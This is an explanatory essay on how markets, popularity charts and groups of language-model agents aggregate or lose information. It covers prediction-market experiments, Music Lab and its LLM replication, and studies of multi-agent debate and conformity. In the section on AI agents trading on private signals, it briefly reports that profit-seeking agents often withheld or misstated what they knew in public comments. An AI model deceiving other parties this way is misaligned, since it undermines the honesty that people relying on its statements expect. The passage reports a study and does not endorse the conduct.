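The matching-coins contract gets stuck only when the coins are exactly fair. If both coins land heads 60% of the time, a trader who sees heads values the contract at 0.60 and one who sees tails values it at 0.40, so the first trade reveals the first coin and the second trader can work out the answer. If the coins land heads 51% of the time, perfect reasoners would still work out the answer, but the first trader would move the price by only about a cent, which real traders might easily mistake for noise.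 The organiser could avoid the problem by adding a contract on the first coin alone. The trader who saw that coin would push the new contract's price to 0 or 1, and the other trader would then know both coins.

The coin example also shows the limits of Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem on agreement. Aumann proved that if two people start with the same beliefs, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal. The coin owners meet these conditions, since both say 50% and both know it, yet if one of them said "heads", the other would know the answer. The theorem guarantees only that they will give the same number, which can be far from what they would believe if they pooled what they had seen.

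### AI agents trading on private signals

Ostrovsky's theorem assumes that traders can infer what others knew from how they traded, however many steps of reasoning that takes. Galanis tested how far AI agents built on language models could follow such reasoning. Three agents traded in each market, taking turns for three, six or nine rounds. Three yes-or-no facts about a company determined whether the contract paid, and each fact had an even chance of being "yes". All the contracts were separable, so ideal traders would have found the right price every time.

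In the easy version, each trader knew one fact and the contract paid if at least two were "yes". In the medium and hard versions, it paid only if all three were. In the medium version, one fact was "no", so the trader who knew it could tell immediately that the contract was worthless. In the hard version, all three were "yes", and the last trader could know this only by correctly interpreting both earlier trades.

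In the hardest version, each trader knew the two facts that "belonged" to the others but not their own, and the contract paid if exactly two facts were "yes". In truth all three were, so it was worth nothing. Each trader saw two "yes" facts and thought there was an even chance that their own was "yes" as well. Ideal traders would have reasoned as follows:

1. The first trader sets the price at 0.50. Someone who had seen two "no" facts would have set it at 0, so everyone now knows that the first trader saw at least one "yes".
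2. The second trader also leaves the price at 0.50.
3. The third trader asks what would have happened if their own fact had been "no". The second trader would have seen one "yes" and one "no", worked out from the first price that the remaining fact was "yes", and raised the price to 1. That didn't happen, so the third trader's fact must be "yes", and the price should be 0.

Traders here can therefore learn something from a price that doesn't move, which they couldn't do in the coin example. The task is a version of an old puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own. The models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seems to have recognised it in the market.

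Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, most of them small or inexpensive. In the easy and medium versions, the median probability on the right outcome was close to 1. It fell to 0.73 in the hard version and 0.50 in the hardest, no better than a coin toss. The averages were worse than the medians because some markets ended with nearly all the probability on the wrong answer. In the hardest version, this happened in more than 19% of the markets in some groups.

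In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. In the three easier versions, these markets reached the right price more often than the earlier models' markets had. In the hardest version, only 16.7% finished within 0.1 of the truth, compared with 18.7% for the earlier models. However, the newer models' failures were less harmful to anyone relying on the price, because their markets tended to end near 0.50, whereas the earlier ones had been confidently wrong.

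People also struggle with long chains of this kind. Galanis cites 2015 experiments in which Terri Kneeland estimated that 44% of people reason reliably through two steps about other people's rationality and 22% through three. The AI agents may also have been hampered by making the same mistakes as one another, since most teams were three copies of one model.

In half of the markets, agents could post public comments. They could have solved even the hardest version at once by commenting honestly, but allowing comments made no detectable difference to accuracy. The agents were competing for profit, so they had little reason to help one another. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40, and another model judged that they often withheld or misstated what they knew. Members of a forecasting team have no such incentive to hide information, which may be why sharing their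 reasoning helped the Good Judgment Project's teams.

### Moving real prices at random

It is hard to tell from ordinary market data whether traders learn from the price, because the same news may move both the price and their opinions. Rasooly and Rozzi avoided this problem by changing prices themselves, independently of any news. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly divided 817 Manifold markets into three groups. In one group they bought "yes" shares until the price rose by five percentage points, in another they bought "no" shares until it fell by five, and they left the third alone.

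The meaningless bets opened an average gap of ten points between the first two groups. If traders had ignored the price and had plenty of money, they would soon have closed the gap. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way.

A random bet could have a lasting effect on the price because traders mistake it for information, because they bet cautiously, or both. Rasooly and Rozzi built a model in which traders mix the current price with their own opinion, as in the first section, giving the price a weight of λ. The simulated price never recovered from a random bet when traders relied only on the price (λ = 1), but it didn't fully recover when they ignored the price (λ = 0) either. In the λ = 0 case, with 11 traders whose opinions ranged evenly from 0 to 1, a price pushed from 0.50 to 0.55 came only about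 40% of the way back, because traders had limited money and didn't want to risk too much of it.

About 9% of the questions also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could find a second opinion. In those markets 47% of the effect disappeared within a week, compared with 23% in the others. This is what one would expect if traders rely on the price mainly when they have no other information. Markets with at least the median number of traders lost 33% of the effect in a week, compared with 17% for those with fewer. Neither difference is quite significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also couldn't assign these features at random, so questions that appear on Metaculus may simply attract better-informed traders.

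The markets were also small, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers excluded any that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency to move, worth $2 in donations to charity at the time. In a 1998 study by Colin Camerer, the effects of bets on horse races faded much faster, within about 20 minutes, although he cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes. In a later experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi made four-point bets in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. The price again recovered only partly over the few days they could observe.

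Small random errors like these do little harm to accuracy. If a price is otherwise a correct probability, shifting it by 2.8 points, half of the gap after 60 days, raises its expected Brier score by only about 0.0008. The larger worry is that someone might move a price on purpose to influence people who read it as a forecast. The five-point shifts may have lasted because the new prices still looked plausible, and Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that traders might resist a much larger shift.

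Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated larger pushes on the price. Their model includes a "whale", a bettor with far more money than the others and a biased view of an election. The researchers had in mind cases such as a French bettor who placed $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024. In the simulations, the whale could move the price temporarily, by an amount that depended on its share of the money in the market. The distortion was larger and lasted longer when other bettors herded towards the price or were slow to take in new information. The researchers chose how strongly the simulated bettors herd, so the results don't measure how much herding occurs in real markets.

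Prices can also be wrong without manipulation when one person holds the important information. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. The overpricing appeared within a day of trading, even in markets where the person concerned never traded.

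Observers in these markets could learn from the price what other observers thought, but none of them knew how the thesis was going. The correction came late, and much of it came from the one person who did know, whose own orders accounted for 38% of the price's eventual movement towards the outcome. The figure for creators of markets about outside events was 9%. Lowering all the prices by a fixed rule would not replace that person's information. A correction that Chen and colleagues learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because the prices mostly failed to distinguish the people who would succeed from those who wouldn't.

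## Song charts built by people and by language models

Traders who follow the crowd pay a higher price, and the event they bet on eventually shows who was right. Popularity charts lack both of these checks on herding, because a hit song costs no more to hear than an obscure one and no later event settles which song was best.

Sales figures alone can't show how much of a hit's success came from its own popularity, because history happens only once. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, imagine arguing with a Harry Potter fan who thinks the books succeeded because they were what people wanted. Settling the argument would require rerunning history several times from the day the first book came out. The fan would be right if it became a hit every time, but if it became a hit only once, luck probably played a large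 part.

### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a small artificial music market on a website called Music Lab. The site offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 visitors, most of them American teenagers. Visitors could click on a song, rate it while it played, and then download it.

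In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,400 visitors to a population that saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the rest among eight populations of about 700 each, which also saw how often earlier visitors in their own population had downloaded each song. The counts started at zero.

A song's share of downloads in the population without counts measures its independent appeal. Comparing that share with its share in the eight populations that saw counts shows the effect of the counts. Those eight had the same songs and similar visitors, so the differences among them show how much a song's success depends on luck.

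In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded songs at the top for visitors who could see the counts.

The researchers measured inequality within a population by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share and approaches 1 if one song has everything. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between two populations, across all 28 pairs of populations and all 48 songs. For the baseline, they repeatedly split the population without counts into two halves of about 700 and compared the halves. The table's values come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

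| | Gini coefficient | Unpredictability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, no counts | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Grid with counts | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Column, no counts | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Column sorted by count | 0.51 | 1.3 |

The average song has a share of 2.1%, so a typical difference of 1.3 points between populations is large. Without counts, the differences are about as large as chance alone would produce in samples of this size.

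A song's appeal still affected how well it did. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts later repeated the experiment with 2,930 participants, who were older on average, and got similar results.

### Trying a song and liking it

A download count can influence which songs people try, or whether they download a song after hearing it. Krumme and colleagues concluded that in Music Lab it influenced only which songs people tried. Part of their evidence is weak because it comes from visitors who saw no counts. Among those visitors, songs with attractive titles were no more likely than others to be downloaded after a listen. The researchers' simulation is more persuasive, because it reproduced the inequality and unpredictability of both experiments fairly closely when the counts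 affected only which songs people tried.

If that is right, the group loses information mainly because people never hear the unpopular songs. In the urn game, players draw a ball no matter what the others have guessed, but a Music Lab visitor learned nothing about a song without clicking on it.

Visitors also clicked more often on songs near the top of the column, even when the order was random, so the second experiment combined the effects of the counts and position. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes later attempts to separate the two. In one, position had twice the effect of the counts, and another experiment modelled on Music Lab found no evidence that the counts had any effect.

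Sorting by something other than popularity could therefore make a chart more predictable. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a model in which the site sorts songs by quality, meaning roughly how likely people are to download a song after trying it. In this model, the best song almost certainly ends up with the whole market, and showing people the counts always increases downloads. But the site must first know each song's quality, which it can't read directly from a chart that popularity has already shaped.

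Counts can also help people find songs they like. In the second experiment, visitors downloaded about 40 songs for every 100 they played when they saw counts and 39 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. When Krumme and colleagues simulated 100,000 plays, the figure with counts rose to 51, because the counts led people to songs that others had liked after hearing them.

### Charts turned upside down

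If people tend to download songs that are already popular, a false chart might become true. Salganik and Watts tested this in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants. In two populations, after download counts had built up, they swapped the counts of the most and least popular songs, the second most popular and the 47th, and so on. New downloads then added to these false counts.

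For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real, but the best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, emphasised the recovery in the same data. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the false counts put the song with less independent appeal ahead. In all 20, the more appealing song then won a larger share of the new downloads than its displayed count would suggest, so the false lead shrank. Among the second half of the visitors after the swap, the song from the top of the true chart beat the song from the bottom by 75 downloads to 74 in one population and by 99 to 58 in the other. The two accounts are compatible, because a false count can bring a song many extra downloads but not enough to keep it in the lead.

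He found a similar recovery in the original experiment, where nobody had tampered with the counts. He split each population's downloads into earlier and later halves and measured how closely the ranking of songs in each half matched their independent appeal. The match improved in 15 of the 16 populations. On average, the rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the grid and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the sorted column.

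For comparison, random samples of downloads from the populations without counts had correlations of 0.79 and 0.75 in the later half. These correlations are inflated because the samples came from the same downloads that defined appeal, so the charts may have been even closer to full recovery than they appear. The recovery applies only to the order of the songs, and the most popular songs could still be much further ahead than they would be without counts.

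### When an early lead lasts

An early lead grows or persists only if people choose the leading option at least as often as earlier people did. Van de Rijt gives an example in which 15% of people would choose A over B on their own, but 95% of the first group happen to choose A. Suppose later people choose A with a probability halfway between 15% and the share of earlier choices they see going to A. The second group then chooses A 55% of the time. If the groups are equally large, the share shown to the third group falls to 75%, and that group chooses A only 45% of the time.

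This is the mixture from the first section, with half the weight on the aggregate. As long as people give any weight to their own preferences, the displayed share eventually returns to 15%, but this can take a very long time. If the first group contains 100 people, the displayed share falls to 55%, halfway back, after about 400 choices in total. If people give the displayed share 90% of the weight, the same fall takes about 100,000 choices. Researchers running an experiment with several hundred people could easily mistake such a slow recovery for a permanent lead.

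A lead can last forever if the response to it is steeper, as in the theory of the urn game. But in the urn experiment that van de Rijt reanalysed, the response was too weak to sustain a mistake. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, only 77% of the next ones were wrong.

He then ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people recruited online, who chose between two options on seven questions about topics such as wallpaper, music and fictional election candidates. Between 31% and 41% of people who saw no counts chose the less popular option. Others saw false starting counts that gave this option about 93% of the choices. The first 100 of these people chose it about half the time, but the other option eventually won a majority on all seven questions.

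The result was different in another version, where popularity also determined which options people could see. Each person could choose only between the options chosen by two randomly selected predecessors, and if both had chosen the same one, the computer recorded that choice automatically. The less appealing option kept its majority on two of the seven questions. Real charts can have a similar effect when shops stock only bestsellers or the press covers only famous people.

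### The same experiment with language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated Music Lab with 13 language models and 168,480 agents. Each agent was a separate run of a model, told to answer as a person of a certain age, gender, country and taste in music. The agents saw the titles of 48 songs newly generated by the AI music service Suno, chose four, read the lyrics without hearing the music, and decided whether to recommend each one.

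For each model, one population of 1,440 agents chose titles without seeing recommendation counts. In the weak-influence condition, eight populations of 720 saw how many times earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles in random order. In the strong-influence condition, another eight populations saw such counts with the titles sorted from most to least recommended. Agents in both influence conditions saw the counts when choosing titles and when deciding what to recommend.

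The main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far a population's recommendations departed from the same model's independent choices:

D = sum over all songs of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations in a population whose agents see counts, and q is its share without counts. The researchers added half a recommendation to every song so that no share was zero. If p equals q for every song, D is 0. Suppose three songs have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% without counts, and the first and third swap shares when agents see counts. Then D is 0.2 × ln(0.4) + 0.3 × ln(1) + 0.5 × ln(2.5), or about 0.27.

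Under weak influence, the average divergence across the 13 models was about nine times the Music Lab figure for people. Under strong influence, it was 1.19, about four times the human figure. If all 48 songs had been equally popular without counts, a population that spread its recommendations evenly over only 15 of them would score about 1.19. The human figure under strong influence would correspond to an even spread over about 36 songs.

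Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, herded much less than the others. The reported ratios imply roughly these averages:

| Divergence relative to people | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 5 times | 1.7 times |
| Eight other models | 12 times | 5.4 times |
| All 13 models | 9 times | 4 times |

The headline figures therefore depend on which models the researchers included. Under strong influence, OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, had more than eight times as much divergence. Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to diverge less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. The more capable models also differed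 in size and training, so the pattern doesn't show that capability itself reduces herding.

In the most extreme populations, a few early agents effectively decided the chart. Under strong influence, songs' shares of recommendations from the first 30 Gemma 3 4B agents correlated at 0.998 with their shares from all later agents. The songs' final shares correlated at only 0.12 with their independent shares. For GPT-5 this second correlation was 0.82, higher than the human figure of 0.56, so its charts still largely reflected what its agents would have chosen on their own.

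Hashemi and colleagues also applied van de Rijt's test for recovery. Human charts had moved back towards independent appeal in 15 of 16 populations, but the models' charts showed no consistent movement, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The early leads may still have been fading slowly. In the simple mixture above, if agents gave the counts 90% of the weight, each doubling of the number of choices would close only about 7% of the gap, which would be hard to detect between the two halves of an experiment.

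### How far people and models can be compared

People and models did different tasks. People listened to songs by real bands, tried as many as they liked and downloaded their favourites, while the models read generated lyrics, tried exactly four and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and say that a group of people needs to do the models' task before anyone can attribute the differences to the models.

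Some design differences probably make the models look more prone to herding. The first 30 people in a Music Lab population made about 40 downloads in total, less than one per song, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. Early human choices therefore predicted later ones less reliably, even if people and models responded to the counts in the same way.

The sorted list has the opposite effect. People were much more likely to click on songs near the top even when no counts were shown, whereas most of the models chose almost evenly from the whole list. Some of the apparent human herding under strong influence is therefore a preference for the top of the page. This preference may also explain why sorting raised divergence nearly fourfold among people, going by the reported ratios, but only by about 65% among the models.

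Herding also weakened when agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four. Mean divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, with a drop in every model. This fits van de Rijt's finding that inferior options keep their lead when people see too few alternatives. Herding remained substantial, however, and making the eight non-reasoning models' answers less random didn't reduce it.

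Each population also consisted of copies of a single model. The personas gave the agents different tastes, but a model that responds strongly to counts will probably do so in most of its personas. Human populations include people who ignore the chart, and their choices help neglected songs recover. A mixture of models might also include agents that ignore the chart, but the experiment didn't test mixtures.

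No song was the correct answer, so a departure from independent choice isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that has seen only the titles of the 48 songs knows very little about them, so it may be sensible to start with those that other agents recommended after reading the lyrics. The independent chart is also an imperfect standard, because a song with good lyrics and a dull title will do badly if few agents open it. Divergence measures how much the counts changed the chart, but not whether the agents recommended better songs.

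## Language models that debate before they vote

The agents in the song experiment could see how many others had recommended a song, but not why. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model work on a question with a right answer, and they can also read one another's reasoning before they vote. One agent's reasoning may expose another's mistake, which a popularity count can't do. But agents may also adopt the most common answer without checking it, so that the final vote reflects fewer separate judgments.

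### Voting without reading

The simplest way to combine a model's answers is self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. A program asks one model the same question several times, without showing it the earlier answers, and takes the most frequent answer. The answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an answer is more likely to be correct if different lines of reasoning lead to it. Developers can also base training rewards on the majority answer.

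The right answer can win with less than half of the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that as the number of votes grows, the right answer becomes almost certain to win if it is the model's most likely answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20%, a single answer is usually wrong but a large vote is almost always right. If a wrong answer is the most likely, a large vote is almost always wrong, as it is among people who share a mistaken first instinct.

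### How a debate runs

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the standard debate procedure in 2023. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe it as follows:

1. Each agent, a separate run of a language model, answers the question and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives its own previous response and those of the other agents, with a request to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. If the responses are too long, a model summarises them first.
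3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds, all revising at the same time.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

An older proposal for supervising AI systems, also called debate, has models argue in front of a judge. The procedure here has no judge.

Du and colleagues reported that debate improved accuracy on arithmetic and reasoning problems. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that groups of models often beat single models, and that researchers mainly credited the agents' different perspectives and their feedback to one another. But five debating agents differ from a single agent both in producing five answers and in discussing them. Measuring what the discussion adds requires comparing the debate with a vote among five agents that never read one another's answers.

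### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues made this comparison with five agents on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judging which of two responses is better. The table shows average accuracy for two small models when every agent could read every other agent's response.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
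| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For both models, voting without debate did best and longer debates did worse. After five rounds, the Qwen group was less accurate than a single agent.

The size of the gap depends heavily on one benchmark, a set of 100 arithmetic problems. Qwen's plain vote got 99% of them right, compared with 76% after two rounds of debate. On the other six benchmarks, the plain vote averaged 73.2% and the two-round debate 73.4%. Leaving out arithmetic makes less difference for Llama, whose plain vote was still 2.5 points ahead.

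The choice between debate and a plain vote mattered less with stronger models. When Choi and colleagues repeated some of the tests with Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4, debates in which every agent read all the others' responses scored within two points of the plain vote. Debate still took more computation, because agents read and wrote several rounds of text.

They also found a possible reason why earlier researchers had seen larger benefits from debate. The grading program sometimes fails to find the final answer in a response. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen scored 67% by plain vote and 75% after debate with Du and colleagues' grading method. When the agents had to state their final answers in a fixed format, the plain vote scored 94% and debate scored 89%. Some of debate's earlier advantage may therefore have come from responses that were easier to grade.

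### Why copying weakens the vote

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of debate. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. The agent picks its answer at random according to these beliefs. It then adds one to the count of each answer it sees, including its own.

Suppose five agents choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, which gives a 60% belief in the right answer. If four of the five then give the right answer, everyone's counts become 7 and 3, and their belief in it rises to 70%. The table shows all the possibilities.

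| Right answers in the first round | Chance of this happening | Everyone's new belief in the right answer | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 16% |
| 1 | 8% | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| 4 | 26% | 70% | 84% |
| 5 | 8% | 80% | 94% |

The new beliefs average exactly 60% when weighted by their probabilities. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that each agent's belief is a martingale if all the agents start with the same counts and read one another's answers. A debate may therefore move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but on average it leaves their beliefs unchanged.

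The vote still gets slightly worse, falling from 68.3% correct before the debate to 66.7% after one round and 66.2% after two. The agents' first answers are independent, but the first round pushes all five agents in the same direction, so their revised answers are correlated. After one round, their errors have a correlation of 0.05, so by the formula from the first section the five agents are equivalent to about 4.2 independent ones.

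The loss is much greater if agents copy more. Suppose 101 agents are each right 60% of the time. A vote among them is right about 98% of the time if they answer separately. If they all adopt the answer of one randomly chosen agent, the vote is right only 60% of the time, even though each agent is as accurate as before.

This model can't explain the large losses on arithmetic, since it predicts that the accuracy of votes will fall by only a point or two. Choi and colleagues say that individual agents' average accuracy stays flat from round to round, but their figures seem to begin after the first exchange. In the first round they list, Qwen's agents averaged 54% on arithmetic, compared with 81% for agents answering alone. Reading the other responses therefore seems to have made the agents considerably worse at arithmetic. On formal logic, their accuracy kept falling, from 49% to 40% over the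 five listed rounds. On medicine and common sense, it stayed nearly constant, as the model predicts.

### When agents can check an argument

The martingale result assumes that an agent treats each answer as a vote and learns nothing from the reasoning behind it. Suppose 60% of agents are right and each compares answers with one other agent chosen at random from a large group. In 24% of cases the agent is right and its peer is wrong, and in another 24% the reverse is true. If agents switch equally often in both cases, average accuracy stays at 60%. If reading each other's reasoning leads half of the wrong agents in these pairs to switch, but only a fifth of the right ones, average accuracy rises to about 67%.

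The benefit is greatest when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. If five agents each have a 30% chance of solving such a problem, most votes will miss the solution. But there is an 83% chance that at least one agent finds it, and if the others can recognise a correct solution, the whole group will then be right.

To estimate how much agents could gain from checking answers well, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to make agents keep any right answer they gave. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83%, compared with 77% for a plain vote. In practice, agents don't have the key and would have to recognise right answers from the arguments.

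*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested whether written arguments help language models reach the right answer. It picked out cases in which an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the full reasoning. It found 487 such cases on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The agent went from wrong to right in 146, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175. The debates produced no net gain for the group.

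Detailed arguments can also make wrong answers more convincing. In a further test, GPT-4o adopted its peers' wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87% of the time when it also saw specific but faulty reasoning. These rates are not typical, because the researchers chose questions on which agents were easy to mislead. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) similarly concludes that weaker models can't judge one another's arguments well enough for debate to work.

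Agents may also improve during a debate simply because they get another chance to think. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), both debating agents and agents that revised their answers alone were more accurate than agents that answered once. On MMLU-Hard, a set of hard questions, the agents that revised alone did at least as well as the debaters for all three models tested. A researcher who compared debate only with first answers would have attributed the debaters' improvement to discussion.

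Debate also removes disagreement that a user could otherwise treat as a sign that an answer needs checking. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate eliminated most of the disagreement that a later checking step relied on. Most of the loss of disagreement occurred even when agents only reconsidered their own answers or saw their peers' answers without the arguments.

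### Right answers that agents give up

Wynn and colleagues tested debate among agents of different abilities. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and gave each group questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Two rounds of debate made the group's vote less accurate in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but some were large. On the general knowledge test, MMLU, the accuracy of the vote in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%.

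Debate helped most on MMLU when the group contained one agent of each kind, raising accuracy from 58% to 63%. The weaker agents presumably learned something from GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 83%, so anyone who knew it was the strongest model would have done better to ask only that one.

Agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right ones, and they were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reliably stop them from abandoning right answers.

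Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) measured the majority's influence more directly in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* by writing the peers' answers themselves. Four small models first answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw answers from six invented peers, without reasons. The models gave up 16% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 63% when all six agreed on a wrong answer. The models corrected 33% of their wrong answers when the peers were divided and 52% when all six were right.

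Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but their design exaggerates the difference. In the divided groups, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making the group unanimous therefore raised the right answer's votes only from three to six, but raised a wrong answer's votes from at most one to six. The questions a model first answered wrongly were probably also harder, as the researchers point out.

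The individual models behind the averages also differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 96% of its right answers when its peers unanimously gave a wrong one, and adopted 98% of the right answers that its peers unanimously gave. The figures for Gemma-2-9B were 18% and 5%. Qwen was therefore about as easy to correct as to mislead, while Gemma usually did not follow its peers.

Larger models may be harder to mislead. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gave in to a unanimous wrong group 7% of the time, compared with 28% for models with 4 billion or fewer. The larger models gave in less often as soon as one of the seven peers was an ally. The smaller ones changed little until the wrong answer had nearly lost its majority. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which used moral questions instead of factual ones, found that a single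 ally also helped newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max, keep their first answers.

### Resisting wrong majorities also means resisting right ones

If agents give up right answers too easily, an obvious remedy is to tell them to hold firm. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the downside of this remedy in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They tested 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question alone, then again after being told that four peers agreed on a different answer. Hussain and Nielbo measured resistance, the share of right answers that a model keeps when the peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the peers are right.

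| Test | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 75% | 60% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 41% | 70% |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 18% | 94% |

Models followed their peers most on SimpleQA, where they could not work out whether their own answers were right. This is reasonable when a model has little evidence, but it makes the model's accuracy depend on the group's. Across the 23 models, those with higher accuracy on MMLU and GPQA gave in less, while size made no difference. The apparent conflict with *LLMs Trust Their Own* may arise because Hussain and Nielbo included no very small models.

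Hussain and Nielbo then tried five instructions that asked for an immediate answer, such as telling the model to reflect before deciding. Every instruction that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity, including one they wrote to avoid this by asking models to judge answers on their merits. When they plotted resistance against receptivity, the results for all five instructions and for no instruction lay close to a single line.

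Reflection, the strongest of the earlier methods, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. When a unanimous group disagrees with the model and one side is right, reflection therefore improves accuracy only if the group is wrong more than about two thirds of the time. On SimpleQA, where resistance rose by 10 points and receptivity fell by 8, it helps if the group is wrong more than 44% of the time. Experiments that only show models wrong peers would make the reflection instruction look beneficial on both tests.

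The exception was having models work through the problem step by step before committing to an answer. On MMLU subjects where one can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, this raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It made no clear difference on subjects that rely on memory. On GPQA, where the models usually failed to complete a correct derivation, it raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other methods did. A model's own derivation helps because it provides evidence that doesn't come from the group.

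Qu and colleagues found no such exception when they asked their smaller models to think step by step. The models gave in to wrong peers less often, but they also accepted corrections less often. They reasoned both before and after seeing their peers' answers, and may have stuck to their first line of reasoning.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) makes independent checking part of the debate. It instructs agents to work out the key steps again before reading their peers' responses, and then to consider an objection only if it identifies a specific wrong step.

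Sounding confident did little to help an agent persuade others. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models answering MMLU questions adopted a wrong answer 23% of the time when peers simply stated it, 19% when the peers claimed to be certain, and 25% when they gave a brief reason. A single peer with the right answer lowered the rate to 15%. A peer who gave a different wrong answer helped much less, so dissent seems to help mainly when the dissenter is right.

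### Diverse starting answers and stated confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to improve debate in two ways. One was to make the starting answers more diverse by sampling ten and picking five that included as many different answers as possible. This raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

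Picking answers this way discards information about how common each one was. Suppose eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways. The five selected answers will include both wrong ones, so the right answer's share falls from 80% to 60%. The models have to make up for this during the debate by identifying the better arguments. In ordinary debates, initial diversity was only very weakly correlated with how much the debate helped (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

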